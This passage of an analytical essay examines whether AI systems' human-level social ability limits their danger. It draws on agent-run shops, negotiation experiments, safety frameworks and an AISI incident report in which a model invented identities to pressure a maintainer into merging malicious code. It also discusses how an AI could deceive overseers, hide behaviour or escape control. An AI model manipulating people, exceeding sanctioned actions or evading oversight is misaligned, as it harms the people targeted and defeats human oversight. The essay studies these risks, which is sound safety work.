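Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm with human baristas. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. New cafés often lose money, so those sums are weak evidence of how well Mona manages. The complaints in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) are more informative. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery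 for 5 a.m. on a Sunday although the driver had no key or door code. Both mistakes resemble the gap that Gu and colleagues found between stating what someone knows and using that information. Mona might well have answered correctly if someone had asked whether the baristas knew about the event. But an agent that had lost the booking among its notes would have made the same mistake.

### Poor understanding or training to please?

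Claudius may have lost money because it didn't see what its customers were trying to do, or because its training made it likely to agree with them whether or not it saw this. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation. After the first phase, it speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. After the second, it compared the agent's outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

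The two explanations predict different behavior. An agent that misreads people should suspect honest customers as well as trust dishonest ones, and should still misread customers when asked what they want. An agent trained to please should make errors that favor the customer, and should be able to describe the trick if asked.

Some of the evidence is consistent with Claudius giving in to customers because it was trained to please. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius called it an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, even though it could state the problem. Poor memory may also have contributed. The same employees whose persistence got them free chips also asked for instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. Persistence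 alone was therefore not enough. Claudius gave in when its training favored helpfulness, but not when Anthropic had presumably trained it to refuse.

Credulity and weak reasoning about the situation explain other mistakes better than eagerness to please does. An agent eager to please would have ordered the Scottish soft drink at once, since that would have delighted the customer and earned a large profit. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive.

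RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that Andon's agent at a retail shop in San Francisco gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the store. The agent refused a reporter who made the same offer for a candle. The sweatshirt might have been a good trade for publicity, so it is hard to judge whether the agent was too easily persuaded without knowing what the video was worth.

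An experimenter could separate the explanations by training one version of a model to be helpful and another to make a profit, confirming that both read people equally well on tests, and having each run the same shop. Anthropic mentions training models for business as a long-term option but did not try it in either phase. The result would affect how to describe the system's capability profile, because a model that recognizes a trick and gives in anyway understands people better than its financial results suggest.

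### Bargaining on someone's behalf

Prices measure skill more precisely than anecdotes do. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

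Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when using Opus and $38 when using Haiku.

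Opus is the more capable model in general, so these results suggest that bargaining improves along with other abilities, which gives some support to the view that social ability won't lag. Like correlated benchmark scores, though, results from two models can't show how quickly bargaining improves relative to mathematics. No person haggled in any of the four markets, so the results also don't show how well either model bargains compared with people.

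The participants hardly noticed which agent had served them well. On a fairness scale where 4 is the middle, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about a third of the time. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent bargains well. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its success once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

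One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. It judged his taste very accurately but missed that he didn't need another, a fact that a short interview might never have brought up. The setting was also friendly, with volunteers trading among colleagues and gift money at stake.

### Debts and complaints

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who were late with payments, partly through a randomized experiment, and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2025), suggests that AI is less able to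 extract promises that feel binding. This need not mean that AI understands borrowers poorly, since people may feel less ashamed of breaking their word to a machine.

Two other randomized experiments with a loan collection firm found an advantage for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents that did not disclose that they were AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94% when the emotion they displayed suited the context. The AI displayed the required emotion more accurately than people did, but this did not always bring in more money. Knowing when sternness will work depends far more on understanding the borrower than sounding stern does. Concealment may also explain part of the advantage, if people take a promise more seriously when they think a person has heard it.

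The evidence from customer service has a larger sample but is ambiguous. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. An AI agent handled standard inquiries, and human workers could step in. Their intervention preserved service quality when the AI faced a technical problem it couldn't solve, but was less effective when the customer had become frustrated or dissatisfied. The AI may have already done damage that a person could not undo, but angry customers are also hard for anyone to satisfy. The experiment took place in August 2024, so the AI system is now old.

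### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate people who hadn't agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on computer security challenges in simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the figures below were calculated by subtraction from AISI's totals.

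| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

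The refusal is weak evidence for the profile in the hypothesis, in which a system is skilled enough to attack software but not to win over one cautious person. Even an agent that wins over 19 maintainers out of 20 could have met this refusal. Human fraudsters also meet refusals, and no professional fraudster has attempted the same task for comparison. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

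The agent may have failed for reasons other than poor social understanding. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment, and the excerpts that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical paper include a public warning that the change contained malware. A persuasive human would also fail if someone inspected the code. The agent had apparently picked the wrong project as well, mistakenly believing it was connected to the challenge. Its tactics do suggest some grasp of people, since invented supporters work only on someone who trusts second opinions. But stories of such frauds are common in text, and a model could copy the method without judging whether it suited this maintainer.

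AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that the people were real. If it treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise, its behavior is a poor guide to how it would handle someone it knew was real. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, although agents with correct instructions sometimes acted outside the permitted limits too.

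The counts also do not give a reliable rate. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but most of the actions came from one agent's long effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Repeated simulations are better for measuring how often a model attempts such actions, though they cannot show whether a real maintainer would have agreed. In September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

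## Arguments about what an uneven profile means for danger

In AISI's most serious case, a maintainer could stop the agent's plan by saying no. If an early AGI is only as good with people as a person is, people might go on stopping it this way. Those who hope so are making an inability argument, which means they argue that a system is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require. Here, they argue that a system that understands people about as well as a person does cannot deceive or win over enough of them to cause a catastrophe, however good it is at engineering.

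The argument fails if the harm needs only ordinary social ability, or if the system can cause it without any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rough idea of what escaping human control would take, including concealing behavior from oversight, planning and acting alone in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. A system might conceal its behavior by lying to a supervisor, but it might also do so without social ability, by altering a log file.

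*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control, but describes persuasion only as a generally useful skill. A system that can't persuade anyone may still be able to escape by other means, as long as it can act alone. The dispute is largely about whether social ability is also necessary or whether other abilities can replace it.

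### How strengths and weaknesses combine

Prunty and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how well AI systems suit different kinds of work. In some tasks, a strength makes up for a weakness, as when someone who forgets to do things gets by through careful planning. In others, the weakest ability sets the limit. Excellent spatial reasoning doesn't enable people to drive if they have never learned to operate a car. Their formula, a weighted power mean, covers both kinds of task:

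S = (w₁θ₁^p + w₂θ₂^p + w₃θ₃^p)^(1/p)

Each θ is the level of one ability and each w is its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. The number p controls how far strengths compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1, S is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low levels count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, S approaches the lowest level. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted abilities is the cube root of the product of their levels.

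Suppose a typical adult has a level of 1 in everything, and a system has a level of 16 in mathematics, 16 in engineering and 1 in social understanding. The system's average is 33/3 = 11, its geometric mean is the cube root of 256, or about 6.3, and its minimum is 1. The table also shows how these measures change if both technical levels double, and then if they rise without limit.

| Rule | Levels 16, 16, 1 | Levels 32, 32, 1 | Ceiling as technical levels rise |
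|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 11 | 21.7 | None |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 6.3 | 10.1 | None |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If S measures the capacity to cause some harm, the claim that social ability caps the danger holds only if p is negative. When p is zero or above, more engineering ability adds to the danger without limit. When p is −1, the danger has a ceiling, but it is three times the typical adult's level.

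The choice of p also determines whether an uneven system counts as more dangerous than an even one. A system at level 6 in all three abilities scores 6 under every rule. It is less dangerous than the uneven system according to the arithmetic mean, slightly less dangerous according to the geometric mean, and more dangerous according to the other two.

The study doesn't measure p for any task, let alone for a catastrophe. Prunty and colleagues use 0 as a neutral default and describe p as an assumption that users should choose to suit their purpose. Changing p made little difference to their results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in first place for 17 of 18 work activities. But the six systems they compared had similar profiles, so this stability is weak evidence about how p would affect a comparison between an even system and a very uneven one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus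 among safety researchers on how to account for abilities that compound each other, and noted that limits set for one ability at a time usually leave this out.

The formula also needs a common scale for very different abilities, because calling social ability the weakest link assumes that it is comparable to mathematical ability. If someone redefined the social scale so that a typical adult scored 10 instead of 1, the minimum in the example would rise from 1 to 10, although the system would be no better with people. The same change would multiply every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the systems' ranking would stay the same.

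A system's weakest ability limits the harm it can do only if the harm requires more of that ability than the system has. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their suitability score measures how well a system's strengths match a task, not whether the system reaches the level the task demands. Suppose that a fraud requires the social skill of a competent salesperson and software that no human could write. A system with the hypothesized profile might have enough of both abilities to commit it, even though social understanding is by far its weakest. This is the simplest objection to the cap and probably the most damaging. It leaves the cap in place only for harms that require more social ability than competent people have.

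### Getting past a social obstacle

A harm may seem to require exceptional social skill only because of how people would go about it. An attacker who wants a company's files can either persuade an employee to reveal a password or find a flaw in the software. Someone who is mediocre at finding flaws needs to be persuasive, but a far-superhuman programmer may not need to be.

Prunty and colleagues recognize this problem in their own method. They asked workers which abilities their tasks require, but the answers describe what the tasks require of a person. Human programmers, for example, rely heavily on planning and practiced routines, whereas AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. The researchers conclude that only observed results can show where the human list of requirements is wrong. A safety assessor who asks security experts what an attack requires runs the same risk,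 because the experts may list a persuasive phone call that an AI system would never need to make.

In a well-known example from the board game Go, programs that could beat the best human players had blind spots that let much weaker players beat them. The programs had become superhuman without an ability that seemed essential to playing well. The example is also somewhat reassuring, because people could exploit the weakness once they knew where to look.

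A system won't necessarily replace a step it does badly with one it does well. Mineault and colleagues discuss a model that repeatedly failed to produce valid chess positions, although it could have written a few lines of code to check them. They attribute such failures to weak metacognition. A system with the same weakness may keep trying to gain access with unconvincing emails when it could break in through the software.

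Some social steps also have no obvious technical replacement. If a plan needs a parliament to pass a law, or engineers to keep running power stations for years, better mathematics won't get them to cooperate. A system might use threats instead of persuasion, but it would still need to predict whether people would give in or fight back.

The social weakness may be temporary. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering work is a bottleneck in much of machine learning research, so a system that is very good at programming could speed up AI development even if it had few original ideas. Developers could then use it to build a successor with better social ability. Social ability might still improve slowly, for the reasons given earlier, such as the lack of automatic grading. Even so, a safety case that relies on a particular weakness would need to be redone for each new system.

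#### Trying again

Repetition can also make up for poor social skill. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of persuading any given employee to reveal a password. If it approaches 200 employees and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

Attempts to fool people are rarely independent, because people notice strange requests and warn each other. In AISI's July incident, for example, someone posted a public warning about the malware. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each person who isn't fooled has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. Each attempt then has a 4.9% chance (5% of 98%) of ending the campaign, so the chance that an attempt succeeds before an alarm is raised is about 2/(2 + 4.9), or 29%.

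| Chance that an unconvinced person raises the alarm | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 9% |

A little vigilance therefore removes most of the benefit of repetition. The attacker can recover some of it by choosing targets who don't know each other, or by contacting all 200 in the same minute, before anyone can report the first message. In the large persuasion experiment of 2026, most of AI's advantage over elite debaters came from speed and volume, and both would help here.

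The independence assumption also fails if the targets rely on the same AI system for protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that shared models can produce correlated errors across the places people use them. Suppose that all 200 employees use one AI assistant to screen their messages, and a fraudulent message has a 2% chance of getting past it. Either all 200 employees receive the message or none do. The chance of at least one failure is 2%, down from 98% if each employee's risk were independent, but a failure now affects the whole company.

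Repetition works against a system that must succeed every time. Suppose it is hiding a project from its supervisors and has a 98% chance of getting through each review undetected. Its chance of getting through 200 independent reviews is about 2%. Limiting a system to human-level social ability therefore protects better against long deceptions involving many alert people than against a theft that needs one careless employee. However, the reviews are probably not independent, since a supervisor who trusted the system last week is likely to trust it again.

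These examples weaken the case for a cap, but they don't show that an uneven system could cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that a system can play a consequential role without beating people in every domain. It adds that anyone who predicts an existential outcome must describe a credible path to a specific and permanent end. That path must account for existing safeguards, what would survive, and the chances of recovery, and the example of a stolen password falls far short of describing one.

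### Why an ordinary conversation misleads

Many people judge an AI system by talking to it and seeing whether it understands jokes, notices their irritation and gives sensible advice about family problems. If the system has the hypothesized profile, these conversations test the one domain in which it is about human-level. People may then think of it as something like a pleasant colleague and assume that its other abilities are also about human-level.

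Suppose two hypothetical systems have the same social ability, but one is ordinary at everything and the other is far-superhuman at engineering. They would say much the same things in small talk. An assessor who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is the second kind should still think so after an hour of small talk, or after many hours, because the conversation is about equally likely with either system.

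The mistake is natural because this kind of inference works fairly well with people. People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, and even the best engineer is within the human range. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers concentrate on the skills that distinguish one candidate from another, since they can assume that nearly all adults share the same basic abilities. They can't assume this about an AI system. Mineault and colleagues say that our intuitions about how AI behavior carries over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark".

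Morris and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which users see a system do something brilliant and overestimate how well it does at its weakest tasks. They connect this with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An engineer who has watched a system solve a problem that defeated her whole team may also accept its advice on how to dismiss an employee, although that advice is no better than a colleague's. The same system could therefore lead some people to underestimate it and others to overestimate it, depending on which of its abilities they had seen.

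Asking technical questions in the conversation would help only as far as the assessor can judge the answers. A non-specialist can't easily tell a good bridge design from one that no human could have produced. The system may also adapt to the assessment. Ordinary social skill is enough to guess what an assessor hopes to see, as job applicants do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that a model with situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances, can distinguish a test from real use, and that this could affect the results.

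The argument relies on what is known about how people judge other people, so it needs testing on people judging AI. An experimenter could let people chat with two systems that have the same social ability but very different technical ability, then ask them to estimate how well each system would do at engineering. Roughly equal estimates would support the argument.

### The golem and the dependent specialist

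A system can cause harm while trying to do what it was told, as well as by pursuing something its developers don't want. In one version of this, which Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend, a system is superhuman in a narrow domain, such as coding or scientific reasoning, but lacks the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrowly defined objective without anticipating the consequences, and it might be easy to misuse.

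One argument is that poor social understanding makes a system more dangerous. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to shorten its waiting list. A system with no grasp of what the managers want might write excellent software that makes appointments so hard to book that patients give up. The list would get shorter, so the system would have done exactly what it was asked to do.

A system with human-level social understanding should avoid a mistake this crude, since any adult knows why hospitals have waiting lists. But it might not use what it knows, a common failure among the models that Gu and colleagues tested. Even if it did, common sense comes from experience of familiar things, so it is a poor guide to how millions of people will react to a technology that nobody has seen before. A system with ordinary foresight and far-superhuman engineering ability could build many such technologies.

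Morris and colleagues also argue the opposite, that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape control than one with an even profile. Such a system may be a specialist that can't carry out a plan across several domains, so it has to rely on people to fill the gaps, which would probably bring closer supervision. Morris and colleagues add that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on one narrow skill. An improvement in a system's weakest abilities could therefore be a better warning sign than another record in mathematics.

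Both points are plausible because they concern different ways a system could cause harm. The golem causes accidents and helps people who misuse it, whereas the dependent specialist is less likely to take control for itself. A developer worried mainly about accidents would want to raise the system's social ability, while one worried mainly about a takeover might prefer to leave it low.

Neither description quite fits a system whose social ability is at the human level. Such a system could fill some of its own gaps by hiring a contractor, explaining what it needs, answering questions and paying on time, as an ordinary manager does. The people it depends on could still notice something wrong and refuse to help, but it would have the skill to find others who were more cooperative. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a floor at their "Competent" level, combined with particular strengths,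 might bring risks expected only from more advanced systems. That combination is close to the profile in the hypothesis.

### The dispute over human models

If understanding people makes a system more dangerous, developers could try to build systems with no model of humans. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into this approach. It was written before large language models became the standard route to advanced AI, when most safety proposals had human models built in.

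#### Looking good and being good

Their main argument concerns independent checking. For example, an AI system might design a new city's public transport network, and the design might look good to its reviewers. If the system has no model of people, the design probably looks good because it is good, but if it has a model of the reviewers, the design may look good because the system has learned what they like.

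In an invented example, 10 of 100 possible designs are good, and reviewers would approve 9 of those. If the system doesn't model people, perhaps 9 of the 90 bad designs also look good by accident, so half of the approved designs are good. If the system makes its designs appealing to reviewers, perhaps 54 of the 90 bad ones look good, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Only 9 of the 63 approved designs, or one in seven, are then good, so approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

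Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student's score reflects her knowledge if she has studied the subject, but her skill at taking exams if she has studied only past papers. They concede that avoiding human models wouldn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a bad design, the developers change the system and try again, so over many rounds they may select a system that fools the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not throughout its search for a design.

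They also worry about programming errors. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small fault could turn a system that predicts people's reactions into one that exploits them. In their toy example, a developer's sign error causes a system meant to satisfy human preferences to work to frustrate them. The same error in a system that solves abstract puzzles would only make it fail at puzzles. Outsiders might also extort concessions from a system that cares about people by threatening to harm them.

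Two further concerns are more speculative. A very detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses as "mind crime". A system that models people, who have goals and make plans, might also develop internal parts with their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this second problem only slightly more likely.

#### A system confined to science

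*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one possible system without human models. Developers would train a "STEM AI" purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect what happens inside a network, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger expects such a system to be much less able to trick people than one that models human behavior in detail. It could still be extremely valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases.

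STEM AI, whose attention is confined to science, is an extreme version of the uneven profile, with social understanding close to zero. Hubinger doesn't consider it safe by default. He thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably develop subgoals that put it at odds with people, since many goals give a system reason to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. Confining its attention to science isn't quite enough to make it safe, because it could think only about permitted subjects and still create another model that thinks about forbidden ones.

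Hubinger also argues that a STEM AI couldn't help developers who hope to use their first advanced AI to make the next one safe, because a system that can't think about people can't work out how to make AI serve them. It is the only one of the 11 proposals with this limitation. A STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests directing it at technologies that might help, such as emulating whole human brains, but he is unsure whether this would work.

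#### The case for keeping human models

The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that developers should accept that AI systems will contain human models and learn to manage the risks. His main reason is that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and only a few serve the developers' purpose. Each bit of information about what people want, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, at best halves the possibilities, so narrowing a million down to one takes at least twenty answers. A system with that much information about human wishes already has a substantial human model, whether or not anyone meant to build one.

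Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, or how to turn a vague request into an exact specification without modeling the person who made it. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who wrote them. Shah also argues that less useful systems would lose out to their competitors. Avoiding human models would then help mainly if one developer were far ahead, or if the whole world agreed to hold back.

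Shah's other reason concerns oversight. Developers can reward a system for its results alone, or they can also judge how it reached them, which may catch a system that gets the right answer by dangerous means. But there is no known way to judge reasoning without relying on human opinion, so the feedback teaches the system about its overseers. Shah accepts that this adds a good deal of human information to a system that does physics, but it makes little difference to one that works in sales, which has to model people anyway.

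Garrabrant has since relied mainly on a different argument, about oversight. If a system is never supposed to think about people, overseers can treat any sign that it is doing so as an alarm. If it is allowed to think about people, they must distinguish harmless thoughts from manipulative ones, which is far harder. Shah agrees that this is harder but is more optimistic that overseers can manage it. He also agrees that a system without human models would be less risky while it was only somewhat more capable than people, since it could hardly plan a betrayal. He worries more about such a system at much higher levels of ability, where it would have both a reason to study people and the means to do so quickly.

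#### A human model at the human level

Both sides mostly discuss systems that have either no model of humans or a very good one, and an early AGI with human-level social understanding would fall between the two. Kumar and Garrabrant, for example, say that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one.

Garrabrant's alarm would be useless for such a system, which would think about people all day for legitimate reasons. Overseers would have to look for manipulation among many ordinary thoughts. The benefits of independent checking would shrink more gradually. In the transport example, a system with an ordinary grasp of reviewers would presumably produce fewer misleading designs than one that excelled at persuasion, but more than one that knew nothing about people.

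Shah's argument from usefulness is stronger when a model's social understanding is at human level. Competent employees follow vague instructions every day with an ordinary understanding of their managers, so the same level of understanding should be enough for most of a model's work. Usefulness alone therefore gives developers little reason to improve social ability further. An ordinary understanding of human wishes might not be enough, however, for work that affects many people in unfamiliar ways.

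The uneven profile matters most for oversight. A system that understands people only as well as its overseers do would still have an advantage in deceiving them, because it would know far more about the technical work. A dishonest mechanic doesn't have to be a gifted liar, because most customers can't inspect a gearbox. Similarly, a system with far-superhuman engineering ability could give its overseers a false reason for a design choice, and they would have to judge it by how honest the system seemed. Checks that don't depend on human approval, such as Lean's check of a proof, would reduce this advantage, but no such check exists for much of engineering.

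## How developers' safety reports handle uneven capabilities

Before a major release, AI developers test whether the new system could contribute to a catastrophe. They publish the results in a document called a system card and compare them with a frontier safety framework, a policy that describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. Developers set separate thresholds for each danger rather than asking whether the system is human-level overall, so a system can be above the highest threshold in one domain and below the lowest in another.

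### Thresholds by domain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories" of ability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A system that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A system that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat, and needs adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

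In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed a model at that level. The ratings below come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Category | High threshold | Critical threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Critical |
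| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | High |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

The cybersecurity rating relies partly on trials against real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In AI research, Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That score was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

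Domain thresholds suit a system with uneven capabilities better than a single human-level threshold because each one concerns a particular kind of harm. A single threshold that required human-level ability in every domain could trigger safeguards long after the system became able to attack browsers. If one superhuman ability were enough, even pocket calculators would need safeguards, because they are superhuman at arithmetic.

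Anthropic's ratings of Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, are also uneven. The company placed the model at CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It also found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research.

A doubling of research speed is a result, so it can serve as a threshold for a system with any capability profile. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes both a result and a comparison to people. A system crosses it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. A very uneven system might achieve the faster progress without being a superhuman scientist, for instance by running experiments very quickly while people supply the ideas. However, measuring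 results detects the change late. OpenAI calls faster progress a lagging indicator, and the acceleration is well under way by the time anyone has recorded several months of it.

### A limit based on one number

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed something closer to a single threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

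Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a test text is half computer code and half conversation. A model with a perplexity of 4 on each half has an overall perplexity of 4. So does a model with a perplexity of 2 on the code and 8 on the conversation, because the overall figure is the geometric mean of the two. The overall figure therefore doesn't show whether a model is even or lopsided.

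Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second limitation is serious for an uneven system because these techniques have contributed a great deal to AI's progress in mathematics and programming. The other evaluations would have to measure whatever perplexity doesn't, probably with separate results for each domain.

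### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's framework once tracked persuasion, a social ability. The first version, from December 2023, listed it alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the old Critical threshold for persuasion, which was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

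OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. The company argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna, of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought the company might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. thezvi agreed that society has a part to play but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

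To join the tracked categories, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or irreversible. Difficulty of measurement is no longer a good reason to exclude persuasion, since the large experiments of 2026 measured it in thousands of people. The harm requirement is a better reason, because most of the influence in those experiments faded within months. But someone can reveal a password minutes after a persuasive conversation, and changing their mind later won't recover the stolen files.

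In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful-manipulation level to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

OpenAI has since added manipulation back to its policies in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers of severity, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

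This argument is reasonable for election interference, since a campaign that uses thousands of accounts leaves traces, and its effect depends on the accounts and audience as well as the model's eloquence. The argument is much weaker if a system manipulates the developer's own staff, because that could happen before release.

Social ability also remains part of two "research categories", whose risks OpenAI is still working to understand. The first is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, including tricking people when necessary. The second is the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, for example by deception. Neither framework has a separate category for reading people or predicting what they will do.

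In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was working on a new version of its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it still rated the model in the three categories from 2025, which do not include persuasion.

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release in the tracked areas. This is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), included inability among four main ways to argue that an advanced AI system is safe. Goemans and colleagues then worked it out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). The argument has five steps:

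1. The developer describes how a harm could come about, such as an attacker using the system to shut down a power grid.
2. The developer identifies something the system must be able to do for this to happen, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software.
3. Its researchers choose a proxy task, which is a safe test that any system with this ability should pass.
4. They give the system good tools, suppress its refusals and try to get its best performance.
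5. If the system still fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability and can't cause the harm in this way.

A developer can use an inability argument for a model in one domain but not in another. OpenAI can no longer use one for Astra in cybersecurity, so it relies there on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. It still uses one in AI self-improvement, where it concludes that Astra isn't capable enough to reach High.

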